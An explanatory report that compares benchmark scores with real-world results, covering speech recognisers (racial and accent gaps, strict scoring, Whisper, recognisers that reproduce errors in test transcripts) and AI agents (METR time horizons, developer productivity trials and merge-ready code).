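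Even the dinner parties left something out. The organisers banned television and recorded music, to avoid capturing copyrighted material.

### Different speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, about 20 hours in total, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%.

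Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Vocabulary could not explain it, because the vocabulary of Google's recogniser, for example, included almost 99% of the words that each group used. The Black speakers' wording was also no harder to predict. The companies did not publish their language models, so the researchers tested this with public ones. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers' words, and lower perplexity means the words are easier to predict.

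Finally, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. On these identical words, the five recognisers had average error rates of about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. This suggests that the gap came from differences in pronunciation and rhythm, and the researchers think the companies had probably trained their recognisers on too little speech from Black people.

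The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional accents might have contributed. But the results also varied among the Black speakers in a way that suggests dialect was important. In Rochester, New York, where a sample of clips had the fewest features of African American English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the clips had the most, it was 38%. (The Princeville interviews were also older and on cassette tape, which can't have helped.)

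The disparity also appeared in medical recordings. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared four recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and all four did significantly worse for Black patients, according to a summary in the 2026 commentary *Beyond Time Saved*.

### Different topics and words

In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) ran three commercial recognisers on 2.2 hours of speech from 50 real customer service calls. They also tested them on the Switchboard and CallHome recordings that Microsoft and IBM had used in their claims about human parity.

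| Recordings | Best published research result | Average of three products |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | about 5% | 11.1% |
| CallHome | about 9% | 17.4% |
| Customer service calls | – | 17.9% |

Much of the gap between 5% and 17.9% came from comparing a research system with a product, and from choosing the easier of two public tests. Nearly half of the 13-point difference was already there on the Switchboard recordings, before any real customer was involved, and the service calls were hardly any harder than CallHome. Szymański and colleagues are right that a company expecting 5% would have been disappointed, but the gap is weaker evidence than they suggest that benchmark scores greatly overstate accuracy in real life.

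The researchers offer two explanations for the products' weaker scores. Research systems usually received the calls already cut into utterances, while the products received unbroken five-minute stretches. Research systems also used language models suited to the test conversations. The researchers did not measure the effects separately. Cutting up the recordings in advance helped Amazon's recogniser only slightly in the later test by Faria and colleagues, so the language models may have mattered more.

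The average error rate on the service calls varied by topic, from 15.4% for one kind of insurance call to 21.4% for travel bookings. Szymański and colleagues suggest that bookings were harder because they contained more dates, times, places and names, which are also the words a booking depends on. Outsiders can't check these results because the researchers could not release the calls or name the products.

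Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook studied transfer more systematically in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020). They trained the same kind of neural network on different corpora and tested each version on speech it had not trained on, including the dinner party recordings and public videos from social media. The figures below are for tests without a language model.

| Training speech | Hours | WER on the same kind of speech | WER on the clearest videos | WER on the hardest videos | WER on dinner parties |
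|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 960 | 2.7% | 28.5% | 50.3% | 79.6% |
| TED talks | 452 | 7.9% | 24.1% | 44.1% | 70.5% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 6.9% | 28.8% | 44.7% | 67.0% |
| Five public corpora together | 4,500 | – | 16.0% | 32.9% | 56.9% |
| Social media videos | 5,000 | 14.6% | 14.6% | 27.9% | – |

The audiobook version's error rate was more than ten times as high on the clearest videos as on audiobooks. A network trained on videos (last row) still got 14.6% of words wrong, so nearly half of the 26-point increase came from the videos being harder. The rest came from training on audiobooks instead of videos, or on less speech, since the video version was trained on about five times as much.

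Likhomanenko and colleagues also asked which public test best predicted accuracy on the videos. Scores on TED talks accounted for about 90% of the variation between their models, while scores on Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, accounted for about 20%. When the researchers combined several tests, the clean part of LibriSpeech and the *Wall Street Journal* test added nothing to the prediction. That analysis had only six data points, so the order of the tests could easily change with other models. Still, no single public test was sufficient to predict accuracy on the videos, but an average of several predicted it well.

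### Strict scoring

Some of the errors counted in these studies may only be differences in transcription style. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of OpenAI's recogniser with two human transcripts of the same 16 hours of podcasts. One transcript included every "um" and repeated word, and the other was lightly edited to make it easier to read. The recogniser's error rate was 11.2% against the first and 9.6% against the second. It fell to 5.5% when the scoring program accepted either version wherever the two differed.

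About half of the measured errors were therefore differences in style. Deleting fillers and repetitions from both transcripts left most of these differences in place, lowering the error rate only from 11.2% to 9.2%. The 5.5% figure may be slightly too low, because the program could also accept mixtures of the two versions that no person had checked.

The problem is worse for dialects without settled spellings. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of ten hours of speech from the collection that had supplied Koenecke's interviews with Black speakers. The transcripts differed from one another by 10% to 20%, and a recogniser's error rate could change by 5 percentage points depending on which transcript was the reference.

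Strict scoring widens the gap between two kinds of speech only if it adds more errors to one than to the other. People often say "um" or restart a sentence in conversation but seldom do when reading audiobooks, so strict scoring tends to exaggerate how much accuracy was lost between the two.

The dinner party comparison avoids this problem because both microphones had the same reference transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues removed fillers, standardised spellings such as "gonna", and then found the same disparity when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Differences in transcription style might explain some of the 35% error rate for Black speakers, but they are unlikely to explain why it was nearly twice the rate for white speakers. In the 2010 bus trial, people checked whether each caller had received a correct answer, so System 3's fall from 89% to 65% of calls completed does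 not depend on spelling.

Comparisons between versions tested on the same Facebook videos are fair because they were scored against the same transcripts, but the rise in error rate from 2.7% on audiobooks to 28.5% on videos also involves a change of transcribers and conventions. Szymański and colleagues had two professionals transcribe the service calls but did not test alternative transcription styles. Of these comparisons, theirs is the most likely to be affected by differences in transcription, especially as Faria and colleagues later found that about half of one system's apparent errors on Switchboard came from the reference transcripts and the scoring.

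### From wrong words to failed requests

Word error rate also doesn't measure how much an error matters to the user. Aksënova and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would choose a voicemail service with a 3% error rate that gets every telephone number wrong over one with a 3.5% error rate that gets the numbers right.

In the 2010 bus trial, Systems 3 and 4 had nearly the same word error rate when researchers called, at 27.9% and 27.5%, but they completed 89% and 75% of calls respectively. Some failures had little to do with recognising words. In 2006, Raux and colleagues listened to 102 Let's Go calls and found that 85% contained at least one turn-taking problem, such as the system stopping mid-sentence because it mistook a noise for the caller. These problems were the main cause of about a fifth of the failed calls. Word errors still mattered a great deal, as the share of successful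 calls fell almost in a straight line as the error rate rose.

Small error rates also add up over a long request, as they do over a card number. As an illustration, suppose that a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that it gets all of a 20-word request right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a recogniser got 95% of words right and its errors were independent, it would get only about 36% of 20-word requests fully correct. To get 90% of them fully correct, it would need a word error rate of about 0.5%.

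Real errors cluster in particular calls, places and voices, so more requests are free of errors than if errors were independent. If all the errors fell in one request in twenty, 95% of requests would be fully correct instead of 36%. The earlier mix of quiet, noisy and overlapping speech, with an overall error rate of 15%, is a less extreme example. If errors were independent and equally likely in every condition, about 4% of 20-word requests would be fully correct. If each request took place in a single condition, with errors independent within it, about 19% would be fully correct, nearly all of them in quiet speech.

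Clustering therefore makes the average request more likely to succeed than the simple calculation suggests, but it concentrates failures on certain people. In the interviews Koenecke and colleagues studied, 23% of Black speakers' clips had an error rate of at least 50%, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

When Let's Go failed to understand a caller, trying again usually didn't work. In 2005, the system correctly understood about half of what callers said, but in early 2006 it understood only 20% of attempts made right after a failure. That figure rose to 24% after the team shortened the prompts and added advice for particular problems, such as asking people to move somewhere quieter.

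## Did training on more varied speech close the gap?

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet. On unfamiliar kinds of recording, it made fewer than half as many errors as an older system with the same LibriSpeech score. By 2026, the best recognisers did about as well as human listeners in a small Dutch study of children's and older adults' speech. But error rates were still high for many languages and accents, and some recognisers achieved top scores on a public test partly by reproducing mistakes in its reference transcripts.

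### How OpenAI trained and tested Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They gathered transcribed recordings from the internet. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English text, and the rest was in other languages, some of it with English translations. Many transcripts contained mistakes, and the researchers filtered out the worst. They also tried to remove transcripts that other recognisers had produced, which often lacked punctuation or were entirely in capitals. The remaining recordings covered a much wider range of voices, microphones, rooms and topics than the standard corpora.

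OpenAI tested Whisper on corpora whose training recordings it had not used, which researchers call zero-shot testing. Developers had usually tested on held-back recordings from a corpus they had trained on. Zero-shot testing is closer to what happens when a customer uses a recogniser on recordings its developer has never heard. It also makes comparisons with people fairer. Radford and colleagues pointed out that a person who takes the LibriSpeech test has usually had no practice on that corpus, while a conventional recogniser has trained on 960 hours of it. A machine could therefore beat people on LibriSpeech and still do worse than they do on most other speech.

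### Two systems with one score

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook system trained on LibriSpeech's transcribed audiobooks.

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper prose (*Wall Street Journal*) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli) | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
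| Calls between friends and relatives (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with Black Americans | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 tests other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The two systems would have looked equally good to anyone who saw only the first row. wav2vec 2.0 reached 2.7% after learning from audiobooks, and much of what it learned did not help with other speech. Whisper reached the same score without training on LibriSpeech. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a system was trained on, because a score is better evidence about other material when the system wasn't trained on the same kind of material as the test.

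Scoring may have exaggerated the difference a little. OpenAI wrote the program that standardised spelling and formatting before scoring, and found that it helped Whisper more than an independent program did on three of the tests: Switchboard, CallHome and the *Wall Street Journal*. But formatting is unlikely to explain a fall in the error rate from 65.8% to 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties.

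The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume. When Radford and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on random portions of their data, the average error rate on English tests fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours to 10.9% with about 54,000. Beyond that, adding more speech of the same mix improved English results little. The full collection, more than twelve times as large, lowered the error rate only to 9.9%.

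Systems with the same word error rate can also differ on the words that matter most. For *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) had 85 people dictate workplace messages containing details such as email addresses, file paths, order numbers and doses. OpenAI's gpt-transcribe and the live version of AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro both had a word error rate of 6.1%, but gpt-transcribe got every such detail right in 61% of the recordings and Universal-3 Pro in 33%.

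Across 19 systems, the correlation between the ranking by word error rate and the ranking by correct details was only −0.28, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. This figure is unstable. The correlation was −0.73 in an earlier version of the study, which covered 12 systems and scored word errors more strictly. The contrast between the two systems at 6.1% does not depend on the correlation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

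The most favourable recent evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, and Google's Telephony recogniser did best.

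The researchers call these results preliminary. In the Flemish experiment, described in Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, participants transcribed only 40 speech samples. A test that small could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. Huisman and colleagues also ran the recognisers on the full test sets that the clips came from, and found that the choice of recordings affected the conclusions about people and machines.

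Another Dutch study, *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025), suggests that broad training can work better than specialised training. General multilingual recognisers outperformed versions tuned to older Dutch speakers when older adults talked to a health chatbot, though some recordings still produced high error rates.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested about 40 recognisers on some 17 hours of English speech, with more mixed results. The ten best systems had error rates of 6.5% to 8.8% on natural conversations between two people, lower than Whisper's on Switchboard in 2022, though the recordings are different. Their error rates were only 2.6% to 4.0% with background music, but 12.5% to 19.5% with noise such as traffic or chatter. All ten made more errors on excited or happy speech than on angry or fearful speech.

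*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on unscripted conversations in 15 languages, recorded in India by more than 36,000 people. The scoring accepted several valid spellings of the same word, so less of the measured error comes from strict scoring than in many older studies. No system kept its error rate below 20% in every language. Average error rates ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another.

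The table shows how much error rates varied within a single study. The last row uses *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which sorts English recordings by subject.

| Study | Systems | Easier speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayllon and colleagues | Ten best | Native English: 4.4–7.0% | English from countries where it is a second language: 6.6–13.0% |
| Bhogale and colleagues | Sarvam Audio | Hindi: 5.0% | Maithili: 24.8% |
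| Mansoor and colleagues | Meta's dictation system | German: 6.5% | Emirati Arabic: 49.4% |
| *GigaSpeechBench* | Google's Chirp 3 | Easiest subject: 6.3% | Hardest subject: 27.6% |

Some of the Arabic errors may be differences in spelling, because Arabic dialects have no settled written form. Meetings and other recordings with several speakers also remain difficult. The best system in *MS-Bench* (2026), a test of such recordings, had a word error rate of 22.5%.

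These results are compatible with the Dutch ones, because Huisman and colleagues compared machines with people on the same recordings, while the studies in the table measured only machines. A recogniser that gets a quarter of the words wrong could still match human listeners if the recordings are hard enough. That seems unlikely for Maithili, since native speakers produced the reference transcripts, but *Voice of India* doesn't report how accurately one person would transcribe the calls in a single attempt.

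### Did newer systems narrow the accent gap?

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. For each set, it calculated the gap between the error rate for the accent with the highest average error rate and the rate for mainstream American or southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

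The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, it widened again with the four newest systems tested, and with the last it was back at the historical average. Developers could easily have missed this, because only 12 of the 61 tests they had used to evaluate these systems in English accounted for a range of accents in any way.

In the worst case Metzger and colleagues found, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and Meta's later MMS. MMS was a separate product, built to cover many more languages, rather than an update to Whisper. Still, average increases were larger for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight sets, and significantly so in six. A newer release date was therefore a poor reason to expect better results for a particular accent, even though the systems usually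 stayed accurate on mainstream American English.

### Invented text

Recognisers can also write words that nobody spoke. On Gujarati conversations in *Voice of India*, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 296%, compared with 20% on Hindi. Only added words can push the rate above 100%, so the model must have added at least 196 words for every 100 spoken in Gujarati. Bhogale and colleagues attribute such extreme results to failures in identifying the language and to hallucination (invented output).

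Whisper and many later recognisers are prone to this because they generate a transcript piece by piece, using both the audio and the text so far. If the audio gives them little guidance, they can still continue with fluent text.

Invented text can do harm without raising the average error rate much. If a recogniser adds a false ten-word sentence to one clip in every hundred, and the clips average 20 words, its word error rate rises by only half a percentage point. Readers can often spot a garbled word, but an invented sentence may look normal, and only someone who listens to the recording will notice it.

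### Did recognisers learn the tests?

Good scores can also come from benchmark optimisation, where the gains are specific to the test. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, looked for this in 11 openly available recognisers. They chose cases where the audio gives no good reason to write what the reference transcript contains. A recogniser that often matches the reference there must be relying on something other than the audio.

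The main test used VoxPopuli, whose reference transcripts contain many mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues had four accurate recognisers transcribe the recordings and flagged every place where all four differed from the reference in the same way. (When testing one of those four, they used only errors that the other three had flagged.) They found 1,113 likely errors, affecting about 3% of the words. People who had corrected a subset of the transcripts by hand agreed with 93% of the errors flagged in that subset.

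The six recognisers with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the reference transcripts. Those with word error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a clip in which a speaker clearly says "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference omits "Thank you". The same six recognisers also left it out, but all 11 included it when a synthetic voice unconnected with the parliament read the sentence.

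The six leaders reproduced about 22% of the reference errors on average, and the other five about 5%. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, reproducing an extra 17% of those errors lowers the measured error rate by roughly 0.5 points. The two groups are at least 0.7 points apart, so copying could explain much of the smallest gap between them, but not all of it.

The researchers next silenced numbers in the recordings and checked whether the recognisers wrote them anyway. On LibriSpeech, some of the highest-scoring recognisers wrote the correct number 30% to 40% of the time. One recogniser filled in a silenced "2011" before "draft budget" in a parliamentary speech.

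Since surrounding words can make a number easier to guess, Lebryk and colleagues also measured how much the remaining sound helped:

audio lift = [log P(reference words | recording) − log P(reference words | silence)] / number of characters

Here P is the probability the recogniser assigns to the missing words, with the surrounding text supplied in both cases. A positive lift means that the rest of the recording made the correct number more likely. That alone does not prove that a recogniser has learned the test, and Whisper's lift was positive too. But Cohere Transcribe's lift fell from 1.52 on the real recordings to 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences, while Whisper's rose from 0.70 to 1.01. The sound of the VoxPopuli recordings was apparently helping Cohere's recogniser predict the missing words.

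**Spelling switches.** The third test used pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli transcripts always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister", while LibriSpeech contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each pair, the researchers calculated how often a recogniser matched each spelling and used the lower figure as its score. A recogniser that always writes "anyone" scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores no more than about 50%. Eight of the 11 recognisers scored above 50% on "anyone" and "any one", and six scored clearly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister".

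Of the three tests, this one gives the weakest evidence of a problem. A careful human might also write "any one" in a Victorian novel and "anyone" in a modern one, and neither choice misleads a reader.

### The new parliamentary recordings

Lebryk and colleagues wanted to know whether the recognisers had learned VoxPopuli in particular or parliamentary speech in general, so they collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all 11 had finished training. The new transcripts had the same kinds of mistakes, including missing courtesies.

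| Recogniser | Errors reproduced, VoxPopuli | Errors reproduced, new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 15% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 17% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 12% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 7% |

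The rate fell for five of the six leaders, most for Cohere's. The average difference between the two groups shrank from about 17 points to about 4, which supports the view that most of the leaders had learned something specific to VoxPopuli. But Phi-4's rate did not change, and four of the five recognisers outside the leading group reproduced more errors on the new recordings. No recogniser could have memorised those transcripts. Some of the matches may reflect a general tendency to tidy speeches, or passages where the sound is unclear. A rate of 10% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of benchmark optimisation.

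The researchers could also reduce the behaviour in several recognisers. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip cut Cohere's rate from 30% to 6%. Removing one learned signal from a single layer of its network cut the rate to 4%. Where removing the signal worked well, scores against the original transcripts got worse, but errors against the corrected transcripts fell by 25% to 40%. These recognisers could evidently transcribe many of the words correctly but wrote what the original transcripts contained instead.

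### What remains uncertain about the cause

Outside the benchmark, the recognisers mostly transcribed what people said. With generic voices, four of the six leading recognisers reproduced fewer than 2% of the errors. Benchmark optimisation therefore inflated their VoxPopuli scores but did not necessarily make their transcripts worse for ordinary users.

Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the behaviour arose. About 40% of the speakers in a widely used copy of the VoxPopuli test also appear in its training recordings, but the leading systems reproduced a slightly smaller share of the errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Developers may have picked the versions of their systems that scored best on the benchmark, or test material may have leaked into training.

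The amount of training data may also matter. Most of the recognisers that reproduced many errors had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR had trained on 40 million. This fits the idea that broad training protects against learning one test, but the 11 recognisers differ in many other ways, and there are too few of them to separate the causes.

Hume AI, the voice technology company behind the study, also publishes *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, a rival to the public tests that the study criticises. Hume's recommendation that developers report results on private recordings therefore favours its own product. But Hume released its code and published the findings with Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public ranking and added two of the three tests to it.

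### Private test recordings

That ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard. *ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ranking covered 86 systems and 12 datasets by March 2026. In May 2026, Hugging Face added private test data, so developers can't train on those recordings or choose the version of a system that best matches the reference transcripts for them.

Results on Hume's recordings suggest that private tests can change the ranking of systems without completely reordering it. ElevenLabs' Scribe led on accents, emotional speech and background sound, while Qwen3-ASR led on conversation. Cohere Transcribe had reproduced the most VoxPopuli errors, so its strong public score was partly a product of the test, but it was also a good recogniser and finished among the ten best of about 40 systems on Hume's recordings.

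A system can fall in the rankings on a private test without having overfitted to the public one. Bhogale and colleagues found that recognisers with strong scores on FLEURS, a public test of read sentences, often did much worse on their recordings of telephone conversations. They suspect overfitting, but conversation is also harder to recognise than reading aloud. New recordings of the same kind as the old test, like the 2026 parliamentary speeches, are better for telling these two explanations apart.

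A test set also can't be kept fully secret when the system being tested is a commercial service. The organisers can withhold the reference transcripts, but they have to send the company the recordings.

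## Do test scores of AI agents predict their results in real work?

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. By November 2026, the best agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But in October, when OpenAI's researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed only an estimated 46% of them without help.

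Test scores correctly showed that agents were improving quickly. But they have been a poor guide to how much everyday work an agent can finish alone, usually overstating it. On a few large software projects, though, agents working with people did far more than their scores suggested.

### How METR measures time horizons

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

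METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time:

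chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person 8 hours and on 80% of those that take 1 hour. Then h is 8 hours and k is two thirds, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
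| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 25% |

The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even so, a 50% horizon of 8 hours offers little reassurance to anyone who needs near-perfect reliability.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents' failures cluster, as speech recognition errors do, so the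 average is of little use to somebody whose work resembles the tasks the agent always fails.

### What the tasks hold fixed

Speech tests fixed the vocabulary, the microphone and the topic. METR's tests fix other things:

- Goal. Each task states clearly what counts as success.
- Scoring. A program can check the result.
- Context. The task is self-contained, so a newcomer can do it without knowing the project's history or the people involved.
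- Subject. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

These choices make the comparison between agents and people fair, because both start with the same instructions. But the choices also limit what we can infer about jobs from the horizon. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't amount to 8 hours of an experienced employee's work.

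METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but their lengths at any one time vary greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent's horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to the length of task it could complete in accountancy, for example. In its original study, METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even within the same test.

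### How well did the trend predict 2026?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It forecast that within a decade agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. That allowance is smaller than it sounds, because at seven months per doubling, a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years.

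In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there would have given a forecast of about 17 hours a year later. But on the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would give about 37 hours, and every 89 days since 2024, which would give over 90.

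The result was closest to the middle forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added much longer tasks by then. Still, a forecast based mainly on the longest record would have been too low by a factor of about two.

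The growth rate seems fairly robust to uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

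Changing the tasks affects the trend more. When METR enlarged its test in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Speech recognition tests have the same problem, since replacing some audiobooks with telephone calls changes a system's score even when the system stays the same.

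The data behind the 2025 results also had very few tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most because the leading models' horizons then lay there. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 and adds that the task topics are public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, even by accident. In the January version, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, as measurements often are near a test's ceiling.

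A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for the models depends on how long it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have required less progress than it appeared to, which makes the speed of the later growth more impressive.

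### Work without an automatic check

METR's November update added longer tasks and some that no program can score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about whether AI could speed up AI research. The exponential growth continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement.

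In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design could pass the bar without being useful. By either account the models were well short of a good researcher, though the second indicates progress. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

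How the companies train models may explain part of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check millions of attempts, but badly for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. If so, the easiest tests to build cover the same abilities that are easiest to train.

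METR has also measured agents by cost, on a task that has a checkable score but no natural end. People and agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that others had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that people needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent improvement, worth about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each and estimated how much one could spend on them before human labour became better value. The estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300, or about 22 hours of human pay. Those models came out before the best ones of late 2026. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, to be a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, partly because of a strong result on a version of the same problem. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was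 uncertain about this.

### Developers working with AI

The horizon measures an agent working alone. In 2025, METR also ran a randomised trial of developers doing their existing work with and without AI tools. AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker compares the two studies because their results seemed to conflict. Horizons were rising fast, but the developers were slower when they could use AI.

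The results can both be true, for much the same reason that fast dictation produced few finished words. When an agent fails METR's test, it only loses a point. When it fails at work, somebody has to notice and put things right:

time with AI = instructing the agent + checking its work + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can do a task in 60 minutes. Instructing the agent takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 15, and if the agent fails, the developer then does the task alone. If the agent fails 40% of the time, the average is 49 minutes, which saves 11. If it fails 60% of the time, the average is 61 minutes, slightly longer than working without it. A developer who knows the project well also works faster than the contractors METR timed on its tasks, which leaves less time for the agent to save.

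METR later collected data with newer tools and got different results, but its February 2026 progress report explains why the size of the change is hard to establish. Developers who rely on AI may keep tasks they would hate to do without it out of the trial, and those are probably the tasks where it helps most. Developers also now run several agents at once, so the hours they spend on one task overlap with the hours they spend on others. The 2025 slowdown is good evidence about experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, but poor evidence about late 2026.

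### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) then looked at whether automatic scoring could explain some of the conflict. Agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the projects' tests and also had people judge, for one attempt at each task, whether the project could accept the change without substantial extra work. They checked for faults in the core function, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other poor code. The agents often got the core function right but still produced code that nobody could use as it stood.

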